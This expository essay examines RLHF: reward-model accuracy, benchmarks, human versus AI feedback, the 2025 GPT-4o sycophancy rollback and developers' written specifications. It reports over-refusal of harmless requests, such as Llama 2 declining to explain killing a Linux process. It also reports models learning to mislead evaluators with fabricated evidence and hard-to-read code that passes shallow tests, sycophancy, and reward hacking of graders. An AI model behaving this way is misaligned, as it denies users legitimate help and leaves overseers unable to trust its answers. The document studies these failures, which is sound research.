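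Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models taken from different stages of reward-model training, with accuracy ranging from 64 to 77 percent on factuality and from about 45 or 50 percent to 70 percent on relevance and completeness. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, rather than the most accurate ones.

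This is weak evidence that accuracy itself does harm. Three other reward models, rather than people, scored the trained policies, and they were less than one percentage point more accurate than the best of the reward models under test. The more accurate reward models had also generally trained for longer, which could have changed them in other ways too. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but didn't isolate that cause.

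Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a clearer explanation of how an accurate reward model can disappoint. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the scores of answers the policy actually writes. If those answers all get nearly the same score, training has little to go on, even if the scores are in perfect order. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the rewards and prove this lower limit on training time:

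time to improve by a fixed amount ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The main experiment treated an existing reward model's scores as the true ones and trained five other reward models to imitate it, some mostly on the policy's own answers and others mostly on different models' answers. It also included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, made by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order.

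| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training prompts paired with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of them | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None of them | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its strongest correlation, 0.94, was with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

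In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did, but with longer training the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse. Variance thus affects how quickly a policy improves, and accuracy affects how far it can improve before over-optimisation sets in. Speed doesn't matter in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

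Variance probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy paradox. Chen and colleagues' best reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less varied scores for factuality.

Developers often rely on benchmark scores to choose a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, higher scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished messages from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

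The new benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. This directly tests whether a reward model has learned a preference where none is justified, which forced choices hide.

RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues claim only that the scores give a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model could give much worse results if it was built on a different line of models from the policy, so they advise against simply choosing the model at the top of the leaderboard. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on the policy.

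Wang and colleagues looked for such a family effect and found a smaller one. Reward models gave answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations more reward than the gold judges' scores supported, but policies didn't exploit reward models from their own family more than others. Wang and colleagues had trained every reward model on answers from all three families, so training on the kind of answers a policy produces may matter more than belonging to the same family.

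The experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to what a policy will learn. They used a Qwen and a Llama reward model, matched at 79.8 percent accuracy, for reinforcement learning. The trained policies were then asked plain factual questions and questions about studies, laws, novels and companies that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | No answer | Details invented about nonexistent things |
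|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before RLHF | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before RLHF | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, so policies trained against it learned to invent detail. Policies trained against the Llama reward model learned to explain how the user could look up the answer instead of giving it, because that model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Neither reward model could check facts. All four policies gave fewer correct answers after training, even though their gold reward on ordinary prompts had gone up.

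This experiment used two Skywork reward models as its gold standard. They rank among the better models on RewardBench 2, but on its factuality questions they picked the accurate answer out of four only 85 and 80 percent of the time, so the gold standard can be wrong.

### Whether winning approval means being right

In Gans's example, collecting new comparisons would solve the problem if annotators saw that Z was a bad answer. As Z became common, they would reject it, and the next reward model would score it lower. But if Z's authoritative tone impressed the annotators too, they would prefer Z, and the next reward model would still score it too high.

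Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could arise in this way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five of the AI assistants they tested. For example, an assistant would often abandon a correct answer when a user merely expressed doubt about it. To look for the cause, they analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether annotators would choose it, after allowing for other features.

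They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It nearly always scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction. A truthful reply that explained the mistake outscored the persuasive one far more often, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower almost half the time. Human judges also sometimes preferred the persuasive false reply.

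The models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF was not the only cause. Selecting answers with the reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Developers have had to deal with sycophancy in released products, including a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Wang and colleagues tested their own policies on 300 of Sharma and colleagues' questions and found that sycophancy did not grow. Their reward models gave about the same score to replies that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to replies that didn't, while the gold judges scored such replies much lower. They conclude that a fault persists if the reward model neither rewards nor penalises it, and grows if the reward model rewards it. Their labels came from the gold judges, so the reward models could not learn a human preference for agreement from them. Human comparisons of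 the kind Sharma and colleagues studied do show some of this preference, so training on them could have a different effect.

Annotators can also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The models either answered questions about a long story or wrote computer programs. After RLHF, the models were no better at either task, but people judged more of their answers correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

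The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they picked out or made up supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote harder-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tended to run but failed others. Nobody had set out to train a deceptive model, but convincing the evaluator earned a reward whether or not the answer was right, and a convincing wrong answer can be easier to produce than a correct one.

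The size of this effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the experiment's code and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. In the reading task, for example, models saw too little of the story they had to answer questions about. After correcting and repeating one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't redo everything, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is still unclear how much ordinary RLHF, with annotators who can check the material, teaches models to mislead.

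An annotator who has an hour and can run the code will accept fewer wrong programs than one who has ten minutes. Giving annotators more time and letting them run code can therefore narrow the gap between approval and correctness, though each comparison costs more. It won't close the gap on questions that annotators couldn't answer correctly however long they had.

### Gains that people confirmed

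Despite these failures, the early studies produced models that people preferred, including the summarisation model that beat human writers. InstructGPT's annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

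Bai and colleagues found that RLHF also improved their two largest models on nearly all the standard language tests they tried, while small models often got worse. Training on ordinary conversation even made models that had already learned to write code better at programming.

Reward models with accuracy of around 70 percent were good enough for this, and a simple calculation shows why. In the earlier case, where a proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise of equal spread, the proxy puts 75 percent of random pairs in the right order. If a policy generates 16 answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, that answer is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect judge would achieve 1.77. The proxy gets a quarter of the pairs wrong but still delivers about 70 percent of the possible improvement, because its errors are mostly between answers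 of similar quality.

The calculation depends on the errors being random, and many of the reward-model errors in these experiments were not. But a shared bias toward long or confident answers does limited damage if training stops early enough. In Gans's example, acceptability rises from 74 to 86 percent before it falls. Most of the early gains came from correcting obvious faults, such as ignoring the instruction or rambling after answering it. People agree about those faults much more than they agree about which of two competent answers is better.

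The human comparisons measured preference, however, and OpenAI's separate tests of truthfulness gave a mixed picture. Its announcement of InstructGPT reported how often models answered truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It also reported how often they made things up on users' prompts:

| Model | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Made things up on users' prompts |
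|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22% | 41% |
| After fine-tuning on human-written replies | 21% | 8% |
| After RLHF as well | 41% | 17% |

The final model did better than GPT-3 on both tests. RLHF made it about twice as likely as the fine-tuned model to answer truthfully on one test, but also about twice as likely to make things up on the other.

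## What deployed models and developers' documents show

The cause of a failure is harder to find in a released chatbot than in a controlled experiment, because companies change many things at once while researchers can change one at a time. But companies also learn how millions of people react. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that early users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

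### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The new version praised and agreed with almost anything. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the chatbot encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

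OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two reports, describes how the update came about. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. In choosing the signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written guidelines, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

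Changing how the signals are weighted is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 2.6 to 2.2. If it has 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 2.4 to 2.2, although neither signal's scores have changed. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning always most strongly optimizes whichever objective is easiest to raise.

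Before the launch, OpenAI's tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but its launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

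To call the update a mistake, OpenAI needed some standard other than its users' immediate choices. The update had passed the most direct test available of whether users would choose its answers, an A/B test in which people judged answers to their own questions without a reward model. A reward model that predicted their reactions perfectly would not have prevented the failure, because it would have predicted approval.

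OpenAI's two reports point to different standards. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. On this account, OpenAI was right to follow users' preferences but measured them too early. The fuller report puts more emphasis on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. It also states that OpenAI is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. By that standard, flattery would be wrong even if users were still happy with the model a year later.

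Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also judged the update by the written standard, telling Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI published no long-term satisfaction figures for the update, so outsiders can't tell whether users would eventually have come to dislike it. Many people complained publicly within days, but they may not have been typical users.

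ChatGPT users who click a thumb are also rating answers to their own prompts, so any flattery is directed at them, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. In *Preference Data*, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Using a second person might reduce sycophancy, but that person has to guess what the writer meant, and long conversations become impractical to collect. Anthropic's early crowdworkers both wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and the laboratory study by Sharma and colleagues found that these workers' choices favoured answers that agreed with them.

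OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery, though this is unconfirmed. But OpenAI's emergency fix on Sunday night was a new system prompt, which the company says quickly reduced much of the harm. If so, a chatbot's behaviour after release depends on its instructions as well as its reward signals.

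That same month, Meta released a different model from the one voters had liked. It announced that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in user votes on Chatbot Arena, but the model on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for these voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model Meta released under the same name had a more restrained tone and placed far lower when Arena later ranked it. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, also released a version with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning instead of the versions that did best on chat benchmarks.

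### Refusals of harmless requests

In 2023, chatbots were notorious for refusing too much. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, released that year, would not explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. It answered that it could not help anyone harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a similar reputation, and the company acknowledged when it announced Claude 3 in March 2024 that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily.

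Lambert attributes these refusals to an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the things developers could steer with RLHF. Many people blamed RLHF itself, but on this view the method worked and developers used it to ask for too much caution. Llama 2's default system prompt also contributed. In August 2023 Meta recommended that developers stop using it because its broad instructions to be careful could cause false refusals. Lambert adds that the complaint faded very fast. Companies kept using RLHF, so the method alone can't have been the cause.

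InstructGPT provides a smaller example of a guideline that may have gone too far. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Annotators may then have preferred hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation, but few developers have gone even this far in tracing a behaviour to a particular instruction.

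The flattering version of GPT-4o probably followed users' reactions too closely, and Llama 2 took its developers' caution too far. Both models' problematic answers could have earned high scores in training. A score does not show whose wishes it reflects, so one has to look at what the developers asked for.

### What OpenAI asked of InstructGPT's annotators

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. For the final evaluation, it told them that when these aims conflicted, they should usually rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They could favour the other answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loans. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying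 to help them.

So the instructions gave annotators a written rule and told them to use their own preference where it did not settle the case. The cancer question from earlier would probably be one of these cases, because the blunt and gentle answers are both true and neither is clearly more harmful. Annotators would have to imagine which answer they would rather receive, and they could easily split 60 to 40. The evaluation would then reflect OpenAI's rule in some cases and annotators' tastes in others, and the results would not show which. When annotators labelled the training data, they put helpfulness first instead, but they still combined OpenAI's instructions with their own judgment, so the reward model learned from a similar mixture. OpenAI also encouraged annotators to rank two answers as tied when they seemed equally good, but the researchers dropped ties before training the reward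 model, so it never learned which answers the annotators thought were equal.

The researchers also asked annotators for a time to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful. They stopped because annotators had to guess too much about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer consistently, but they are less direct measures of the harm the researchers cared about.

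InstructGPT's researchers named several groups when they discussed whom they had aligned the model to. Paid annotators made the choices, following instructions the researchers wrote. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts and so decided which subjects came up. Customers' interests can conflict with those of the people who use their products, as when a customer wants a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. The customers were also not typical of the public, since OpenAI had drawn most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

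Nineteen of the annotators answered a survey about themselves. About 22 percent were Filipino, the same share were Bangladeshi, and 17 percent were American. Three quarters were under 35. The researchers thought it impossible to train one system that would match everyone's preferences or make trade-offs everyone would endorse. OpenAI said in its announcement that the model was biased towards the values of English-speaking people because it had learned to follow instructions in English.

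Annotators can only apply a standard to the answers they see. OpenAI told them in the instructions for the final evaluation that a good answer corrects a false premise. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, the answer should point out that she didn't. When the researchers asked the finished model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. If they were right, the training comparisons had too few examples to teach the model this part of the standard, however clearly OpenAI had written it down.

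### OpenAI's Model Spec and public input

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for how models should behave. It covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for honesty, personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). OpenAI keeps revising it, and an update of 18 August 2026 clarifies, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). InstructGPT's researchers had encountered that problem more than four years earlier.

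In its shorter report on GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. User feedback would then teach a written standard, much as in Coyne's extension model, where annotators apply the designers' judgment. But few ChatGPT users have read the Model Spec, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had read their instructions. A thumbs-up probably means that the user liked the answer, not that they judged it to comply with OpenAI's guidelines. Such ratings can therefore teach the Model Spec only where users like what OpenAI recommends, and many users like flattery, which OpenAI recommends against.

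In the fuller report, by contrast, OpenAI lists whether users like an answer and whether it follows the Model Spec as separate things to consider when designing the rewards. Users' reactions are then part of the standard, and training has to trade them off against the written rules. Both descriptions may be accurate for different signals, but they imply different treatment of a popular answer that breaks a rule. The approval is an error in the data if thumbs ratings are used only to teach the rules, but it counts in the answer's favour if approval is a goal of its own. In the second case, the result depends on weights that OpenAI has not published.

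OpenAI has also asked the public what the standard should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the points on which they didn't. People's judgments could therefore change the rules themselves, which would affect far more answers than any single preference comparison.

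According to OpenAI's post about the data, survey participants not only ranked answers but also rated written criteria for a good answer, and could add their own. A positive rating meant that the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and the size of the rating, from 0 to 10, showed how much the participant cared. These ratings capture some of people's reasons and how strongly they feel, which a choice between two answers leaves out. But they don't provide a common unit for comparing one person's concern with another's.

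OpenAI decided which disagreements should lead to changes, so participants had no authority over the outcome. It also chose the prompts, using parts of the Model Spec that people could plausibly see as matters of opinion. The agreement is useful evidence that the guidelines are not eccentric, but it does not mean that the public authorized them.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in separating comparisons from human preferences. In Constitutional AI, a method it introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model does much of the judging. As Lambert describes it, the model first criticises and revises its own answers using principles drawn from the list, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. Next, a language model reads two answers and a principle, such as one against encouraging violence, and picks the better answer. The developers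 then train a reward model and a policy as in ordinary RLHF.

These comparisons serve to teach a written standard. If the judging model picks an answer that violates the principle, the label is wrong, however many people might have preferred that answer. The labels don't depend only on the principles, though, because the judging model also selects for quality, and its standard of quality comes from its earlier training, which may include human comparisons.

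Anthropic's constitution has since changed from a list of principles into a longer text that explains the reasons and intentions behind them. Lambert says Anthropic released this version alongside Claude Opus 4.5, and that people inside the company had called it a "soul document". It describes the character and values Claude should have and how it should behave. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, has said that Anthropic uses the document to guide supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples instead of scores. A model could therefore learn part of what the document describes without any comparisons between responses. Lambert thinks the document probably guides later reinforcement learning too.

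Explaining the reasons behind rules can help with cases that no rule covers. Such an explanation is also closer than a record of choices to the standard for an assistant's role that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted. But a document does not show how well its developer has trained a model to follow it. Lambert points out that one company might work hard to follow a mediocre specification while another makes little effort to follow an excellent one.

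### Where developers use human comparisons in 2026

In InstructGPT's training, comparisons decided nearly everything after the first fine-tuning. Developers now use several sources of reward, and a high score means something different for each:

| Source of the reward | What a high score predicts or shows | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Annotators would probably choose this answer | The choices, usually under written instructions |
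| AI comparisons | A language model would probably choose it | The principles or instructions for the judge |
| Rubrics | It meets the criteria for this particular prompt | Some of the criteria, or guidance for writing them |
| Automatic checks | It has the right result or passes the tests | The tasks, and the answers or tests |

Published training recipes have shifted from preference data toward reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained R1, released in early 2025, on reasoning problems with checkable answers until it stopped improving, and used reward models for general preferences only in the final stage, to refine the result. According to Lambert, a popular recipe in 2026 is to train several specialist models,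 mostly with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

Automatic checks work only where a program can recognise success, but even a request for a poem can have a checkable part. Lambert gives the example of asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers can ask a model for the poem once with this condition and once without it, then label the poem that obeys it as the preferred one, which produces preference data without anyone having to compare the two. A person, or a model standing in for one, still has to judge which of two goldfish poems is better, because the program can only check the first letter of each sentence.

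AI comparisons are cheap enough that Lambert recommends newcomers start with them, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In some studies, the best results came from sending a set of hard cases to people and the rest to a language model. NVIDIA has combined human comparisons with AI feedback for its Nemotron models. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture they use for their latest models.

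Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased. The evidence on human judgments supports the claim of noise better than the claim of little bias. People often contradict themselves, but they also tend to prefer longer and more agreeable answers. AI judges add other biases, such as a preference for their own answers. Human data may still be better for many purposes, but the GPT-4o update showed that a large amount of human feedback can lean in one direction.

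Rubrics break a vague judgment into a list of criteria. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance. It also includes a sense of intrigue and engaging language as criteria. A language model usually writes the rubric, and a language model checks each answer against it. Two judges should agree on whether there are five artifacts, but they could easily disagree about whether an answer is intriguing. Criteria like that narrow the question but still depend on taste, and someone has to decide how much weight to give intrigue relative to accuracy.

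Character training aims to give a model a chosen personality. Researchers have also found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and they can strengthen or weaken a trait by adjusting these patterns. They can also use the patterns to find training examples that would push the model towards an unwanted trait. Developers have to specify the personality they want first, because they can't use the technique to learn which one people would prefer.

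Work on character also shows a weakness of judging answers one at a time. Lambert describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress. Sixteen turns in, the user asked whether it could be just the two of them forever, and the model replied that it wanted that too. When the researchers limited how far the model's internal activity could move from its usual assistant persona, the model answered kindly but warned against isolation. Each earlier reply may have looked only slightly warmer than the last, so comparing individual replies might never have revealed the drift. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the GPT-4o failure, writing that it had not fully considered how interactions develop over time.

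Developers evidently still want human comparisons for evaluation as well, even when they train models with other rewards. Lambert notes that Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reached annual revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within eight months of launching a service that tests companies' models on users.

### What outsiders cannot check

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy. Under these commitments, users' approval is one piece of evidence among several, and the company can override it based on its own standards.

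That promise concerns releases and does not show what standard the company applies in ordinary training. Lambert argues that the practice of RLHF has drifted from its motive of matching models to human preferences toward making models more effective. The 2026 recipes support this, since developers keep whatever combination of rewards improves the finished model. Making a model effective can be a good goal, but a company that wants better test results has reason to care only whether the labels help, and not whether its annotators represent the people whose preferences RLHF was meant to capture.

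Lambert also argues that outsiders cannot trace a written specification through the training data to a model's behaviour. They can read the Model Spec and question the model, and Guo and Wolfe's tests measure how well OpenAI's models follow the document. But when a model fails, the tests don't show whether the annotators misunderstood the guidelines, the reward model learned them badly or another reward outweighed them. Nor do they show that human comparisons were responsible when a model succeeds.

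Companies and their data suppliers agree on detailed instructions for annotators, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI published InstructGPT's instructions but later removed them, and Lambert recovered a copy. A typical smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for several weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early data. Contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

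Without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. They also cannot establish why a particular behaviour appeared, since that would take the original data, the weights on each reward and the means to retrain the model with one of them changed. The failures that companies do publish are also a skewed sample. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update because the flattery was so obvious that people noticed within days. A milder version that users enjoyed and no tester questioned would probably still be in use, with no public report.

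## Whether the problem is fundamental or a matter of tuning

People who build chatbots have long known that the reward score differs from what they care about. They disagree about how much of that difference better methods could remove.

### Proxy objectives

In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations. Developers can't compute the true objective they care about, so they build and optimise what Schulman calls a "locally-valid approximation". Annotators' choices stand in for what users want, the reward model stands in for the annotators, and the trained policy only roughly maximises the reward. Each step can take the result further from the original aim.

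Lambert credits the talk with distinguishing three kinds of error. Approximation error arises when a reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly. Estimation error arises when it learns accidental features of its training set. Optimisation error arises when developers train the policy too hard against the reward model.

All three errors measure distance from people's preferences, so they assume those preferences provide a definite target. Suppose a reward model predicts exactly the 60–40 split between the gentle and blunt answers to the cancer question. Its approximation and estimation errors on that pair are zero, but the developers still have to decide which answer the chatbot should give.

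Schulman was fairly optimistic about reducing the errors, according to Lambert, who heard his talk and described it in the Interconnects newsletter article *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. For example, over-optimised models tend to repeat themselves, but annotators will probably reject the repetition in the next round of comparisons. Schulman also suggested using AI to help annotators judge answers faster and better.

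In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert still calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF and says RLHF can never fully solve it, because the reward is itself a learned model. In traditional reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers intend the reward to capture the whole task, as when a chess program gets a point for winning.

This argument shows that some gap will remain, but not how large it must be. It also has little to do with inconsistent annotators, since policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments over-optimised even though the simulated judge was always consistent. The problem isn't confined to learned rewards either. Lambert says in his lecture that models trained on checkable tasks now exploit the programs that grade them.

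Over-optimisation seems to be only partly a problem of measurement. Lambert describes it as one of measurement, not generalisation, because the policy does get better at earning the reward. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on more data could withstand more optimisation before answers got worse, so some of the harm came from the reward models generalising poorly to unusual answers.

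### What people who train models value it for

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, describes the most ambitious purpose of RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and developers train the model to take highly rated actions. He also warns against assuming that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. An annotator comparing two answers to the cancer question sees the text but has to guess what the family will do after reading it.

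Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argues that it predicts whether an answer looks good to people rather than whether it solves the problem, and that if training goes on too long, the policy soon learns to get high scores without solving the problem.

Lambert thinks that what looks good to people has real value. After preference training, Tülu 3's answers kept the same facts but changed from a single block of prose to a definition followed by headings and numbered lists. If RLHF makes a model more enjoyable to use, Lambert counts that as a benefit whatever the benchmarks show. The same stage of training also improved Tülu 3's mathematics and coding, whereas Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that preference training made people like their model more but lowered its benchmark scores.

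Another view is that post-training draws out abilities the model already has. Lambert compares this to a Formula 1 team that spends the season improving everything around a fixed chassis. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing only the post-training. That post-training included more than RLHF, so the gain can't be credited to human comparisons alone. Lambert now thinks the view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers use.

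Schulman attributes much of RLHF's success to people finding it easier to compare good answers than to write them. The Llama 2 developers, quoted in an ICML 2023 tutorial, credit the way people and models work together during annotation.

These purposes need different degrees of precision. A rough idea of what readers like is enough to improve an answer's layout. Christiano's strategy needs people's judgments of consequences to be right, or at least wrong in ways developers can detect.

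### Which problems count as fundamental

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort 23 problems into two classes. They call a problem tractable if developers could reasonably address it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Their definition of RLHF includes a separate reward model. Fifteen of the problems concern human feedback and reward models:

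| Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | | |
| Finding representative annotators and getting good feedback from them | Tractable | Developers can select and train annotators better |
| Some annotators have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | The same |
| A malicious annotator can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and checks would help |
| Annotators make careless mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and checks reduce them |
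| Annotators don't see all the relevant information | Tractable | Developers can show them what the policy sees |
| The way developers collect examples introduces bias | Tractable | Developers can choose examples better |
| People can't judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
| Models can mislead people | Fundamental | People will always be fallible |
| Better data costs more | Fundamental | The trade-off is unavoidable |
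| Richer kinds of feedback take more effort | Fundamental | The trade-off is unavoidable |
| **Reward models** | | |
| A reward function struggles to represent one person's values | Fundamental | No model captures context perfectly |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This limits AI alignment in general |
| Reward models can generalise badly from correct labels | Fundamental | A finite sample can't cover every possible answer |
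| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | It remains possible while the reward is imperfect |
| Testing reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Developers can pay for thorough tests |

Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They call careless mistakes tractable even though nobody can eliminate them, and poor generalisation fundamental even though better sampling would reduce it. Lambert wrote in the newsletter article that many of the labels seemed technically the wrong way round, but did not say which. Lambert also thought the paper described problems with the current technical setup more than with RLHF as a whole.

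The result of this test depends heavily on what counts as RLHF. Training a separate reward model for each group of users fits the paper's definition and avoids the limits of a single reward function, but developers still have to decide how to treat each group. Direct preference optimisation arguably falls outside the definition, yet it still assumes a single hidden reward. Changing the method therefore may not solve a problem labelled fundamental.

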